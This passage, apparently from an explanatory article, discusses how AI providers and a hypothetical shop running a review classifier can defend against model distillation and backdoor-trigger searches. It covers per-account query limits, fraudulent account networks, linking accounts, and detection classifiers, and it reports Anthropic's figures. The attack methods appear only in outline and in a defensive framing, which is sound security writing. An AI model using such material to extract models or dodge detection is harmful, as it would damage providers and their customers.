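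The shop also has to decide whether the limit resets. If each account gets 100 new queries every day, an attacker with 50 accounts can finish the search in ten days. A lifetime limit prevents this, but a customer would need an exemption after 100 reviews, and attackers can apply for exemptions too. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic said that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through programmes for education, security research and start-ups.

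The same report describes one reseller that operated more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing any that Anthropic banned. At 100 queries each, 20,000 accounts could make two million queries, enough for 40 trigger searches or about 30 proxies of the kind in the example.

A strict limit on exchanges per account can still make a large campaign much harder. According to Anthropic, Moonshot had more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts, so the average was at least 3,400 per account. With a lifetime limit of 100 per account, Moonshot would have needed at least 34,000 accounts. Such a limit hinders someone copying a chat model's abilities far more than someone looking for one trigger in a small classifier.

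To apply the limit to people rather than accounts, a provider has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic connected DeepSeek's accounts by their identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to compare the suspicious activity they see with what other providers and resellers see. The shop could easily notice a careless trigger search, because the same reviews would keep arriving with different words in front. An attacker who trains a proxy on varied, real reviews would be much harder to detect.

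Detection across accounts may have become more effective. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports that early evidence suggests its new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The methods include tighter control over how reasoning data moves between accounts and a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it. According to the Tribune, Anthropic also bans persistent abusers, caps their use or bills them for blocked queries, and has turned away significant revenue. The company puts its false alarm rate at less than 0.1%, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to single requests, the system could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate ones.

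These figures come from Anthropic, which can count only the extraction it recognises. They measure how much of Claude's hidden reasoning distillers obtained, not how many ordinary answers. Anthropic can protect that reasoning and still give customers the answers they pay for. The shop can't, because the only output it has left to protect is the label, which its honest customers also need.
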